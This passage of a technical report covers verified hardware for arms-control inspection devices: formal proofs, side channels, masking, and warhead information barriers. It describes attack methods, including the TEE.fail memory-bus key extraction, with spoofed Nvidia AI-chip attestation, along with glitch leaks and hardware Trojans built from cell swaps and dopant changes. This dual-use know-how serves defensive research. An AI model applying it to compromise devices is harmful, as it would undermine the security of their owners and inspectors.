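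The last step is the slowest. A single signature takes tens of millions of cycles, and the formulas describing the circuit's state would soon become too large for the solver. So at intervals, for example at branches, Knox proves that each register in the circuit holds the same value as in the assembly program. It then replaces the two formulas for each register with a single new symbol, so the next stretch starts from simple formulas.

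### The signer and the hasher

Athalye and colleagues verified four devices by running each of two applications on two processors. The certificate signer stores a signing key and signs messages, but has no command that returns the key. The password hasher combines each password with a stored secret, so someone who steals a database of hashed passwords can't test guesses without the device. The processors are PicoRV32 and a modified version of Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. The modified version has a simpler multiplier and a different reset circuit.

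| | Certificate signer | Password hasher |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (lines) | 40 | 30 |
| Driver | 100 | 100 |
| Software | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Hardware with Ibex | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Hardware with PicoRV32 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Proof about the application | 500 | 200 |
| Checking time with Ibex | 80 hours | 6 minutes |
| Checking time with PicoRV32 | 100 hours | 8 minutes |

The hardware proof for Ibex took another 310 lines. The specifications also rely on HACL\*'s definitions of the cryptographic algorithms, which the table doesn't include.

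The proofs rule out several kinds of bug, each at the level where it would appear. The F\* proof rules out buffer overflows, arithmetic mistakes and error messages that reveal too much. For example, the signature algorithm can fail for several reasons, but the specification has only one error reply. So the software always computes a signature, then overwrites it with zeros if any check failed. This way, neither the reply nor its timing reveals the reason for the failure. Knox's check of the circuit rules out secret-dependent branches, variable-time instructions and faults in the processor's pipeline that this program would trigger.

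With Ibex at 100 MHz, the signer produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial modules. Most of the difference comes from CompCert, since the same device produces 8.1 per second with an ordinary compiler. The slower rate would easily be enough for an inspection device that gives one answer per container.

### What a change costs

Parfait proves that Ibex executes this particular program correctly and without extra leaks, not that it executes every program correctly. Developers can therefore use a processor that wasn't designed for verification, but each proof applies to only one combination of hardware and software.

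When the application changes, the developer has to prove the new software against its specification and then run Knox again on every processor that will use it. The second application, a password hasher, took two hours to write and verify. When the processor changes, the application proof stays valid, but someone has to tell Knox where the new processor keeps its registers and memory. For PicoRV32 this took ten lines and two hours, and then Knox had to repeat the full check. Both times come from the people who built the tools, and the hasher is a thin wrapper around HACL\*, so an outside team should expect to take longer. With Granite, by contrast, a new program needs only a quick automatic analysis.

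The restriction may hardly matter for treaty logic, because the two sides would want to fix the software and the circuit before the first inspection anyway. The tools and designs are open source, so each side could repeat the 80-hour check on its own computer.

They would have to trust more than Rocq's kernel, however. Parfait uses three separate proof tools, and only arguments on paper connect their results. VRASED also combined several tools, and attackers later broke it. Athalye defends using three tools, arguing that a single tool would probably have taken many more person-years. They would also have to trust the Z3 solver, KaRaMeL and the program that converts the circuit into formulas. And if the specification omitted the limit on guesses, a device without one would pass verification.

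Other limits concern the hardware. Out-of-order processors would need new techniques, because their registers correspond less directly to the assembly program. Parfait doesn't support cryptographic accelerators, although Knox does when used without Parfait. Every component must have exactly predictable timing, so the designs use ferroelectric memory instead of flash, because flash data sheets don't specify timing to the cycle. The original definition also excludes true random number generators, but Zhao (2024) has since added them. The signer doesn't need one because it derives its random-looking numbers from a secret key and a counter.

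An inspection device would also need a radiation detector. In the verified modules, all data comes in through wires the attacker controls. Athalye lists as future work both trusted inputs, such as a confirmation button, and connections to other instruments. A proof for treaty logic would have to extend the definition so that the detector supplies the secret measurement while the inspector controls only the command wires.

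## What proofs leave out when an attacker has the device: TEE.fail and masked circuits

Knox and Parfait defend against an attacker who controls every outside wire of a device. An attacker with the device on a workbench can also measure its power use, pick up its radio emissions, heat it, cut a wire or connect to its memory. In an inspection, the host or the inspector will often have this kind of access, because somebody has to store the device between visits.

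### What the designers exclude

The designers of the main verified systems state that their proofs do not cover most of these attacks. Granite's theorem leaves out power use and physical access, and Lau also excludes timing differences within a single clock cycle. Athalye and colleagues describe Parfait's proofs as catching bugs above the level of the cycle-by-cycle digital circuit, so the proofs do not cover voltages or emissions. The proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine assume correct hardware, and AWS (2026) assigns protection against physical attacks to the server's separate security chip.

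Komodo relies on the hardware to protect against attacks on the memory chips, either by encrypting the memory or by keeping it on the processor chip. Ferraiuolo and colleagues exclude side channels such as power use.

These limits are sensible for a server in a guarded building whose owner the customer trusts, but they suit an inspection poorly because the person who can open the device may be the adversary.

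### A circuit model without voltages

Write F for all the logic in an RTL description:

    next state = F(current state, inputs)

The formula for noninterference has no variable for current, temperature or light. Suppose an 8-bit register holds 0 and then loads a secret number. Loading 255 changes all eight bits, while loading 1 changes only one. Chips use noticeably more power when wires change value, so loading 255 draws more current. But both loads take one cycle, and neither number reaches an output, so the device satisfies noninterference.

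*Side Channel Secure Software* (Bloem, Hadzic and colleagues, 2025) lists power, execution time, electromagnetic radiation, temperature, sound and photon emission as side channels. An attacker can use them without disturbing the device. To recover a key from power measurements, the attacker predicts the power use for each possible value of a small part of the key, then sees which prediction best matches the measurements.

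The proofs about runs of any length use induction, which requires every step to follow F, and a fault can violate that requirement. If a drop in the supply voltage makes a register miss an update, the chip has taken a step that F doesn't allow and may reach a state that the proof doesn't cover. In VRASED, for example, flipping the bit that distinguishes "reset" from "run" could cancel the reset that protects the key. Cutting or adding a wire changes F, so the proof no longer describes the chip's circuit.

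### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, demonstrated a physical attack on modern servers. The attack targeted Intel's SGX, Intel's newer TDX (which protects whole virtual machines) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main commercial systems for protecting programs from a server's owner. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, using mostly secondhand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

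TEE.fail extracted the key behind the attestations of an Intel server that counted as fully trusted and up to date. Anyone with that key could sign a statement that a program was running under Intel's protection when it had none. On AMD's servers, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though the program used constant-time code from the cryptographic library OpenSSL and AMD's latest defence against attacks on encrypted memory was switched on.

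The Intel result also undermined Nvidia's attestation for AI chips, which relies on a protected virtual machine to attest to the rest of the computer. The researchers passed the check by presenting an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, while running AI workloads without protection. If an inspector relied on such attestations to monitor a data centre, the host, who owns the servers, could send a false statement with a valid signature.

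The design assumption that failed was that deterministic encryption would be enough to protect the memory. With deterministic encryption, the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without knowing the key. Suppose a program writes two secret numbers, one after the other, to the same place:

| Secrets | What an observer sees |
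|---|---|
| 7, then 7 | two identical ciphertexts |
| 7, then 9 | two different ciphertexts |

If the observer's view in the noninterference formula included the memory connection, the formula would fail here, however strong the cipher.

SGX on personal computers had avoided this weakness, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support a terabyte on servers. The server versions also lack the earlier protection against someone altering memory or replaying old contents.

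Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies had responded similarly to two earlier attacks on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. But many customers buy these products specifically so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server.

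The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and described software countermeasures as likely to be expensive. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only particular processors whose location they know. These checks would do little for a treaty if the host runs the facility, so the inspector would need its own control over who enters.

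### Would a verified monitor have helped?

A verified monitor running on the same hardware would not have stopped the attack. A monitor controls which software may read which page, but the researchers took the keys from the memory bus, which the monitor does not control. The monitor's proof would still have been valid, because it assumes that the hardware protects the memory.

The OpenSSL result shows that proofs about constant-time software wouldn't have helped either. Granite's theorem has the same gap. It treats memory as part of the machine, so its observer never sees the data that passes between the processor and memory.

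Ferraiuolo and colleagues, who designed Komodo, identified the relevant assumption eight years earlier because they had to state what their monitor needed from the hardware. They warned that AMD's proposed memory encryption, which lacked integrity protection, would scale to large memories "at the cost of weaker security". The alternative, memory on the processor chip, is too small for an AI server. But an inspection device that adds up detector counts needs so little memory that it could do without external memory, though an attacker could still measure its power use.

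### Masking and the probing model

Masking makes power measurements less useful by never storing a secret in one piece. To mask a secret bit s, the device picks a random bit m and stores two shares:

    s0 = s ⊕ m
    s1 = m

⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If the secret s is 0, the shares s0 and s1 are 00 or 11, and if s is 1, they are 01 or 10. Either share alone is 1 half the time, whatever the secret. Someone who learns both shares can compute s as s0 ⊕ s1.

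The probing model turns this into something a program can check. It represents a power measurement as the ability to read a few wires inside the chip. With d + 1 shares, the aim is to resist an attacker who reads any d of them:

    for all secrets s and s′, and every choice of d wires,
    distribution of their values given s = distribution given s′

Noninterference requires the observed values to be identical for every secret. In a masked circuit, the values may change from run to run because the shares are random, but each value must appear as often for one secret as for any other.

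Computing on shares is harder than storing them. Take an AND gate with secret inputs a and b, each split into two shares. Writing products for AND, the answer expands to

    ab = (a0 ⊕ a1)(b0 ⊕ b1)
       = a0b0 ⊕ a0b1 ⊕ a1b0 ⊕ a1b1

The circuit has to divide these four products between two output shares without putting a or b back together. One way is to add a new random bit r to both shares:

    c0 = a0b0 ⊕ (a0b1 ⊕ r)
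    c1 = a1b1 ⊕ (a1b0 ⊕ r)

The two copies of r cancel in c0 ⊕ c1, leaving ab. Each product combines one share of a with one share of b, so it reveals nothing about either secret. Every wire after the XOR with r equals 1 with probability 1/2. An attacker who reads any single wire therefore learns nothing about a or b.

Without r, the first output share would be

    c0 = a0b0 ⊕ a0b1 = a0(b0 ⊕ b1) = a0b

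When b is 0, this wire is always 0. When b is 1, the wire is 1 in half of all runs, so an attacker who watches it for a few dozen runs learns b.

The brackets matter too. The circuit (a0b0 ⊕ a0b1) ⊕ r also computes c0, but its first step puts a0b on a wire. An equivalence checker, like the ones Hickey used to compare Verilog with the netlist, would accept this change because the outputs agree. *Controller–Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High-Level Synthesis* (Sarma, Chaudhuri and Karfa, 2026) lists this kind of regrouping among the optimizations that design tools apply automatically. Engineers therefore have to check the masking again after such a tool processes the design.

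### How a glitch recombines the shares

The argument for the AND gate covers only the final value on each wire. In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times, so a gate's output can change several times within a clock cycle before it settles. These brief changes, called glitches, use power.

Suppose r is going to be 1, but its wire still carries a 0 from earlier when the other signals arrive. For a moment, the gate that produces c0 computes

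    a0b0 ⊕ (a0b1 ⊕ 0) = a0b

This is the same leak as in the circuit without r. The wire takes its correct value a fraction of a nanosecond later, but its power use has already depended on b.

The usual remedy is to store a0b1 ⊕ r in a register and do the final XOR on the next clock cycle. The register captures its value only after r has arrived, so the last gate never receives a0b1 without its random bit. This adds a cycle and some area.

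A checker accounts for glitches by treating a probe on a wire as revealing every signal that feeds into that wire, back to the nearest registers. Sarma and colleagues ran an existing checker, REBECCA, on a masked AND gate of this type, with and without the register. Without the register, the gate passed when the check covered only settled values but failed when it covered glitches. With the register, it passed both checks.

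REBECCA also rejected secure designs. When a controller reuses one multiplier for several products, REBECCA checks every pair of inputs the wiring allows, including pairs the controller never selects. Sarma and colleagues avoid these false alarms by checking each state of the controller separately, with only the inputs it can select in that state.

Shares can also combine when one replaces another. If a bus carries a0 and then a1, the number of wires that change depends on a0 ⊕ a1, which is the secret. *aLEAKator* (Amiot, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) reports this leak on an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. The program loaded other data between the two shares, but that data travelled over a different bus, so the first share was still on the original bus when the second arrived.

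### What current checkers can handle

The tool *aLEAKator* simulates a processor's RTL while it runs a masked program, using symbols for the secrets and the random bits. One simulation therefore covers every value they can take, though only for that program. Amiot and colleagues tried it on five small processors: ARM's Cortex-M3 and Cortex-M4, and the RISC-V cores Ibex, CV32E40P and Coco-Ibex, a version of Ibex with added defences against power measurement.

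With the tool's help, they removed every reported leak from a masked AND operation and a masked multiplication on all five. These results assume an attacker with one probe and cover leaks caused by glitches and by successive values on the same wire.

The tool proved a complete AES encryption program secure on four of the processors, but only against a probe that sees settled values, one cycle at a time. In the stronger model, the check took 19 to 39 minutes and did not prove the program secure, though Amiot and colleagues present that running time as a success. On the Cortex-M3, the tool could not rule out a leak in 8,329 of 10,113 cycles, some of which may be false alarms. The researchers had hardened this program only for the simpler model, and said that a secure version in assembly language would take a long time to write.

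They then measured the power use of real Cortex-M3 and Cortex-M4 chips running the original and hardened versions of the two smaller programs. After 500,000 measurements of each, the original versions leaked clearly and the hardened ones showed no detectable leak. In three closer comparisons on the Cortex-M4, the tool had flagged every cycle in which a leak appeared. This is good evidence that the model includes the effects that matter, at least on these chips. The researchers add that they can't guarantee the manufactured chips exactly match the RTL they checked.

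Whether a masked circuit passes verification also depends on how much one probe is assumed to read. Suppose a circuit masks all eight bits of a byte with the same random bit, so that it stores either the byte or the byte with every bit flipped. Each bit alone looks random, so the circuit passes if a probe reads one bit, but an attacker who reads the whole byte can narrow the secret to two possibilities. Amiot and colleagues therefore check whole signals when they verify software.

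The check gets much harder as the attacker gets more probes. For one part of a masked hash function with three shares, the tool had to examine about a million pairs of wires for an attacker with two probes. For an attacker with three probes, it had to examine 357 million triples.

Exact checkers can in practice handle only a few thousand cells of this kind of hardware, according to *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026), so larger circuits require cruder methods. Iskander and Kirah examined Adams Bridge, an open-source accelerator for post-quantum cryptography with 1.17 million cells. Their first test flags any wire that depends on both shares of a secret, and running it on all 30 masked modules took 8.7 seconds. When they also followed the shares through registers from one cycle to the next, 12 modules that had looked clean became suspect.

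A more precise test on one module of 5,543 cells proved 198 of its 363 flagged wires safe and left 165 for engineers to examine. The method assumes that the attacker uses one probe and that the circuit has no glitches, so the masked AND gate without a register would pass.

### Proofs about a limited number of faults

A designer can include faults in a proof by limiting how many the attacker may cause:

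    for all inputs, and every set of at most k faults,
    the device gives the correct answer or raises an alarm

An inspection device might store its decision in two registers and switch its light off if they disagree. Flipping one register turns the light off, which both sides can see, but flipping both changes red to green without an alarm. The registers therefore meet the requirement for k = 1 but not for k = 2. A single fault on the wire between the comparison and the green lamp can also turn the light from red to green without an alarm, so the proof must either exclude faults on that wire or show that something else checks it.

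The number of cases grows quickly. On Hickey's chip, which has 902 registers, a 1,000-cycle run has 902,000 places where a fault could flip a bit, and over 400 billion pairs of places. The effect of each fault also depends on the software. *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (2024) argues that earlier methods scale poorly because they treat hardware and software as one block, and proposes dividing the processor into parts.

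A limit of k faults also has to match what an attacker can do. A precisely aimed laser might flip one bit, but a drop in the supply voltage can disturb many registers at once, which counts as many faults in the proof. Engineers can test how a particular chip responds to lasers and voltage drops, but new equipment may make the old limit wrong.

Proofs about masking have similar weak points. They assume that the random bits are unpredictable and new for each use. An attacker who forces r to 0 with one fault breaks that assumption and turns c0 back into a0b. Separate proofs against probes and faults wouldn't rule out an attack that combines the two. Sarma and colleagues mention VERICA, a tool that analyzes leakage and faults together. The probing model used for *aLEAKator* also leaves out coupling, in which a signal on one wire affects a neighbouring wire.

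In an inspection, masking uses random bits to protect the host's secret from the inspector's instruments. If the inspector supplied these bits, it could choose predictable ones. The host can safely supply them if there is also a correctness proof that the answer is the same for every choice of random bits. Without that proof, the random input could serve as the hidden switch that the inspector fears.

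### Seals and enclosures

An enclosure can limit the physical access that the proofs leave out. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, for example through a seal whose random pattern nobody can reproduce. A tamper-responding enclosure contains sensors and erases the device's secrets when they detect an attack. IBM's 4769 security module, for example, destroys its keys and permanently stops working.

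The host and the inspector need different things from an enclosure. If the host stores the device between visits, a seal may be enough for the inspector, who can reject a device with a broken seal before relying on its answers. If the inspector takes the device home, a seal protects the host much less, because the inspector may have read the secret before anyone sees the damage. In that case, the host would need the device to erase its measurements, either after each inspection or when someone opens the case.

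Enclosures don't stop every measurement. An attacker can still measure power use through the supply cable unless the designers filter the supply, and blocking radio emissions requires shielding. An enclosure around the processor alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the memory connection runs outside the processor. The enclosure would have to cover the memory as well, which makes repairs harder.

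Erasing secrets automatically also creates a way to sabotage an inspection. The IBM module must stay within set ranges of temperature, humidity and air pressure, so a cold cargo hold could disable it by accident. A host who expects a red light could disable it on purpose. The parties would have to agree in advance on what to do when a device fails, perhaps keeping a sealed spare and requiring a repeat measurement within a fixed time.

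The guarantee processor proposed for AI chips would also depend on a secure enclosure. But sealing the enclosure makes it harder for the inspector to examine the contents, and offers no protection if someone substituted or altered the chip beforehand.

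## A processor for two rivals: US and Russian warhead inspection equipment

Nuclear laboratories have worked since around 1990 on electronics that a host and an inspector could both trust. A warhead's gamma rays and neutrons depend on its materials and their arrangement, so the full measurement would reveal part of the warhead's design. The laboratories therefore usually build a detector that shows only an agreed answer, called an information barrier.

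Early designs put a filter between the detector and the computer that analyzed its data. According to *Trusted Processor*, by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, a loose filter let secrets through and a strict one made the result unreliable. Later designs put the whole analysis inside the barrier, so the computer can use all the data and only one bit comes out.

Kütt and Glaser describe two ways the parties can define "yes". With the attribute approach, the device checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. With the template approach, it compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector saw the host remove from a missile. The recording is secret, so someone has to store it safely between inspections.

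### Certification and authentication

The host and the inspector both need to trust the device. Arms control specialists use the term certification for how the host satisfies itself that the equipment won't reveal anything sensitive, and authentication for how the inspector gains confidence that the reported answer is true.

Certification can conflict with the inspector's need to trust the equipment. For example, a transmitter that emits random noise would help certification by hiding any faint radio signals leaking from the electronics. But the inspector would then have to trust an extra transmitter inside the device, so Kryukov and colleagues rejected the idea.

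*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) found less conflict in the design itself. Ten of its fourteen design principles serve both parties, including simplicity, complete documentation and parts that can be fully inspected. The harder problem is who handles the device last, because both sides want a final private look and only one can have it. The host wants to make sure that the inspector hasn't added a transmitter, and the inspector wants to make sure that the host hasn't added a switch.

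### The Sandia and VNIITF processors

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, developed a "trusted processor" for information barriers. Its Russian counterpart VNIITF evaluated that processor and then began designing its own, which Kryukov and colleagues, a team from both laboratories, describe. They set four requirements:

- **Non-intrusiveness:** no secret leaves the device without permission.
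- **Validity:** neither interference nor deliberate tampering can distort the data.
- **Transparency:** both sides can fully understand how the device works.
- **Authenticity:** the device matches an agreed reference copy.

The time needed to analyze a measurement can reveal information about the mix of isotopes in the object. To counter this timing channel, the device waits for a fixed interval before showing its result. Opening the case during a measurement resets the processor, clears its memory and cuts power to the detectors.

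To make the device easy to examine, the designers ruled out an operating system and chose to write all the software in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction. They allowed only two-layer circuit boards, because an inspector can see every connection on them without X-rays. This excluded off-the-shelf computer modules. The designers thought programmable logic chips would be the most transparent option but would take a long time to develop. They preferred signal-processing chips to general-purpose processors, partly because some can erase their internal memory when they receive an external signal.

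The designers worried most about a hidden switch, meaning anything that makes the device measure correctly in tests and falsely in use. They expected a line-by-line review to find any switch in the software, but they weren't confident of finding one in the chips. In the worst case, the components might contain a "shadow processor" that changes the answer when it receives a secret signal. Buying ordinary parts from several makers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The designers therefore shielded the case to block such a signal and added sensors that reset the device if they detect one.

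Shielding can't block every trigger. A host could send a signal through the detector itself by placing a weak radioactive source next to the warhead. A circuit that counts measurements and falsifies results after the fiftieth needs no outside signal. The device's operating mode could also serve as a trigger. In "open" mode, the inspector connects a computer and watches intermediate results from known sources. In "closed" mode, the device measures the real object and shows only the answer. A hidden circuit that can detect the mode could give correct results in every open test and falsify them only in closed mode.

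### Dividing the device between the parties

Another Sandia system, TRIS, used two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure. The "red" computer handled the secret measurement, and the "black" one received the harmless result and interacted with the user, so the host mainly had to worry about the connection between them.

*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposed letting each party supply the modules it cares about most, in a way the other could still trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to the red and black sides. The host provides the red hardware, the inspector provides the firmware that runs on it, and each party brings its own black side to receive the result.

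This division of work makes cheating harder for both sides, because the host builds the hardware without controlling the program, and the inspector's program has to send its results through that hardware. But even if the hardware releases only one bit per measurement, the inspector's firmware could use that bit to answer a question the parties never agreed to, such as whether the warhead contains more than a certain mass of material. The host therefore needs to check what the firmware computes, and the inspector needs evidence that the hardware executes the firmware correctly. A proof like Parfait's, for that firmware on that hardware, would meet both needs.

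### A processor from the 1970s

Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the inspection can make a green light appear whenever it wants. Kütt and Glaser therefore built their device around an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor nobody could have designed with warhead inspections in mind.

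The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Hobbyists have worked out its complete circuit from photographs and built a large working replica from separate transistors. Its limited power also leaves little room for a hidden program. Many earlier information barriers were much more complicated, although their designers had also aimed for simplicity. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's previous prototype ran Linux on a board whose processor and circuit design were proprietary.

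The Apple device records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into twelve bins and compares these with the template:

    χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T

Here M is the measured count in a bin and T is the template's count. If the template has 100 counts in a bin and the measurement has 110, that bin adds 1 to the total. The parties negotiate how large χ² may be before the device rejects the object. In tests with small laboratory sources, the device detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

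The age of the design is good evidence against a backdoor in the original chips, but a host could put a new chip in an old package, so the inspector would still have to open some of the chips and compare them with the published photographs. The device also needs two newly designed cards, one to supply the detector's high voltage and one to digitize its signals. Their schematics are public, but the argument from age doesn't apply to them.

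The template is another weak point. Glaser's 2018 talk *Hardware Security at the Limit* describes keeping sensitive data only on punched cards, which the parties can store separately from the computer. It also presents a way to avoid electronics in the critical part of the measurement by using a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof.

### No formal proof of the hardware

The papers on the VNIITF processor, the split design and the 6502 device describe no formal proof of the circuit or its software. The designers relied on simplicity, documentation, testing and custody. This isn't surprising for the older projects, because tools that could prove a whole device correct down to its wires, such as Knox, appeared only in 2022.

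One recent Sandia prototype relies on proofs about cryptography. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes how it encrypts the measurement so that inspectors can later analyze it on their own equipment without learning the secret data. This could remove the need for a trusted computer to do the analysis. The inspector must still be sure that the data came from the real warhead, and the host must be sure that no secret data leaks before encryption.

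Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, comes closest to asking for the kind of proof that the designers of Granite and Parfait produced. In Brotz's plan, the parties first agree on a complete list of what the device may do. At each step of development, they check that the result does everything on the list and nothing else. Once they trust one version, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit. Checking what something new does is harder, and Brotz writes that in many cases the tools are still a research topic or don't exist. Brotz suggests adapting the error-finding tools that chip makers already use.

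### From the proved RTL to the netlist

One such tool is the equivalence checker, which can show that a netlist computes the same thing as the RTL. Suppose the two versions of a circuit are:

    RTL:      y = (a AND b) OR (a AND c)
    netlist:  y = a AND (b OR c)

The checker gives both circuits the same inputs and XORs their outputs. A solver then looks for inputs that produce a 1. No such inputs exist here, so the circuits are equivalent. If the netlist were just a AND b, the solver would return a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 as a counterexample.

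For a chip with registers, the checker usually pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and proves by induction that the two registers in each pair always hold the same value.

Equivalence checking between the RTL and the netlist catches a circuit that gives false answers after the fiftieth measurement. The circuit's counter has no corresponding register in the RTL, so the check must cover every value the counter could hold, including 50, and it finds the false answer without simulating fifty measurements. Both parties can run their own checkers if the host is willing to share the RTL and the netlist. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that synthesis preserved every security property, because a synthesis tool can undo masking without changing any output.

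A further program compares the layout's transistors and wires with the netlist. After that, the comparison has to involve the chip itself.

### Choosing which copies to take apart

A close examination usually destroys the chip, so the inspector can't examine the one that will do the measuring. Non-destructive methods exist, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, note that these methods either need a particle accelerator as an X-ray source or can't show fine enough detail.

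MacArthur and colleagues recommend random selection instead. The parties design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine in any way it likes. The host can allow this because the copies that leave have never measured a warhead. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

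Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one to use and three to take apart. If the examination always recognizes a rigged device, the host's chances are:

| Rigged copies | A rigged copy is in use and the inspector finds none | The inspector finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host can do no better than about 13%, and at that point it will probably be caught. This works only if both sides guard the copies from the moment of selection, because otherwise the host could swap the chosen device for a rigged one. MacArthur and colleagues warn that guarding the copies this way can become cumbersome and expensive.

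Testing the chosen device on site is a useful but limited addition. The obvious test is to measure an object whose contents the inspector knows, without giving the device that information beforehand. For a warhead detector, that object would contain kilograms of nuclear material in the host's own building, so it is hard to keep the host from knowing which test object is in use.

The table also assumes that the inspector can recognize a rigged chip under a microscope. If the inspector can't, the host can rig all ten without being caught.

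### Hunting for changed cells

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design, manufacture or delivery. In 2005 an advisory board to the US Department of Defense warned about the military's dependence on chips made abroad. Nobody had reported a real hardware Trojan by 2013, according to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues. The paper also explains why ordinary tests are weak evidence that a chip has no Trojan. Factory tests check for manufacturing defects, and the people who write them don't know what a Trojan would look like. Comparing a chip's power use with that of a known good chip typically misses changes smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design.

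Another option is to photograph the chip and compare it with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label by size in nanometres (nm). A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each contain a gate or a register, with filler cells in the gaps. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four put a working cell where the layout showed only filler, and six replaced one cell with another.

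Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it changed the design files. The blue team then had to find the differences. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and used software to compare them with the design files cell by cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
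|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, some caused by dust and debris, which is few enough for people to check by hand. The method is practical for an inspector with a few sample chips and several weeks. Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and software to improve the results on the smallest chip.

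### Opposite gates that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out whether image quality was really the problem. Their software compares the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. It combines up to 50 examples of each type of cell and keeps only the dots that appear in most of them, to get a clean pattern for that type.

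The newer method found all six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip and reduced false alarms there from 343 to 91. It did much worse on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the images looked like vias and caused more than 5,000 false alarms. The older method handled that chip well, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

Some cells with opposite functions have exactly the same pattern of vias, so sharper pictures of this kind won't tell them apart. One example is a buffer, which passes on its input, and an inverter, which flips it. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none, though some pairs were nearly identical. A real attacker would choose these pairs instead of picking changes at random, as the red team did.

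To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues laid out 28 nm and 65 nm versions of a chip with the Ibex processor, but manufactured neither. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. On such a chip, a verified monitor would no longer protect anything, even though its proof, the RTL and the netlist would all be correct.

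A test that checks privileges would detect a crude swap like this, just as a test with a known source would detect an inverter in front of an inspection device's green lamp. A Trojan that waits for a trigger requires changing more cells, so the inspector has more chances to find one that looks different.

Designers can remedy this by telling their tools not to use any cell from an identical pair. For the 28 nm chip, this excluded nine types of cell and increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an inverter, but it would look different from every cell in the design. The parties to a treaty could easily make this a design rule, and the host and the inspector could each check the netlist for forbidden cells.

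### Changes below the wiring

The rule doesn't help against an attacker who changes the silicon inside a cell. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how each region of a transistor conducts. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the type of dopant in an inverter can make its output always 1 without changing any wire or transistor outline.

They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage encrypts a 128-bit number c with a 128-bit key K:

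    r = AES(K, c)

Normally both K and c are unpredictable. The Trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows, so only 2^n outputs are possible. With n = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, which a computer can search quickly. The output still looks random because AES scrambles even very similar inputs. The output passed the generator's built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. In an inspection device, the same change could defeat masking.

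*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal the change. Becker and colleagues had believed a year earlier that microscopes would miss it. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface. Where a contact connects to a large conducting region, new electrons quickly replace them, and the contact looks bright. Where the region is small, the contact stays positively charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark. The type of dopant determines the size of the region, so a changed transistor has the wrong brightness.

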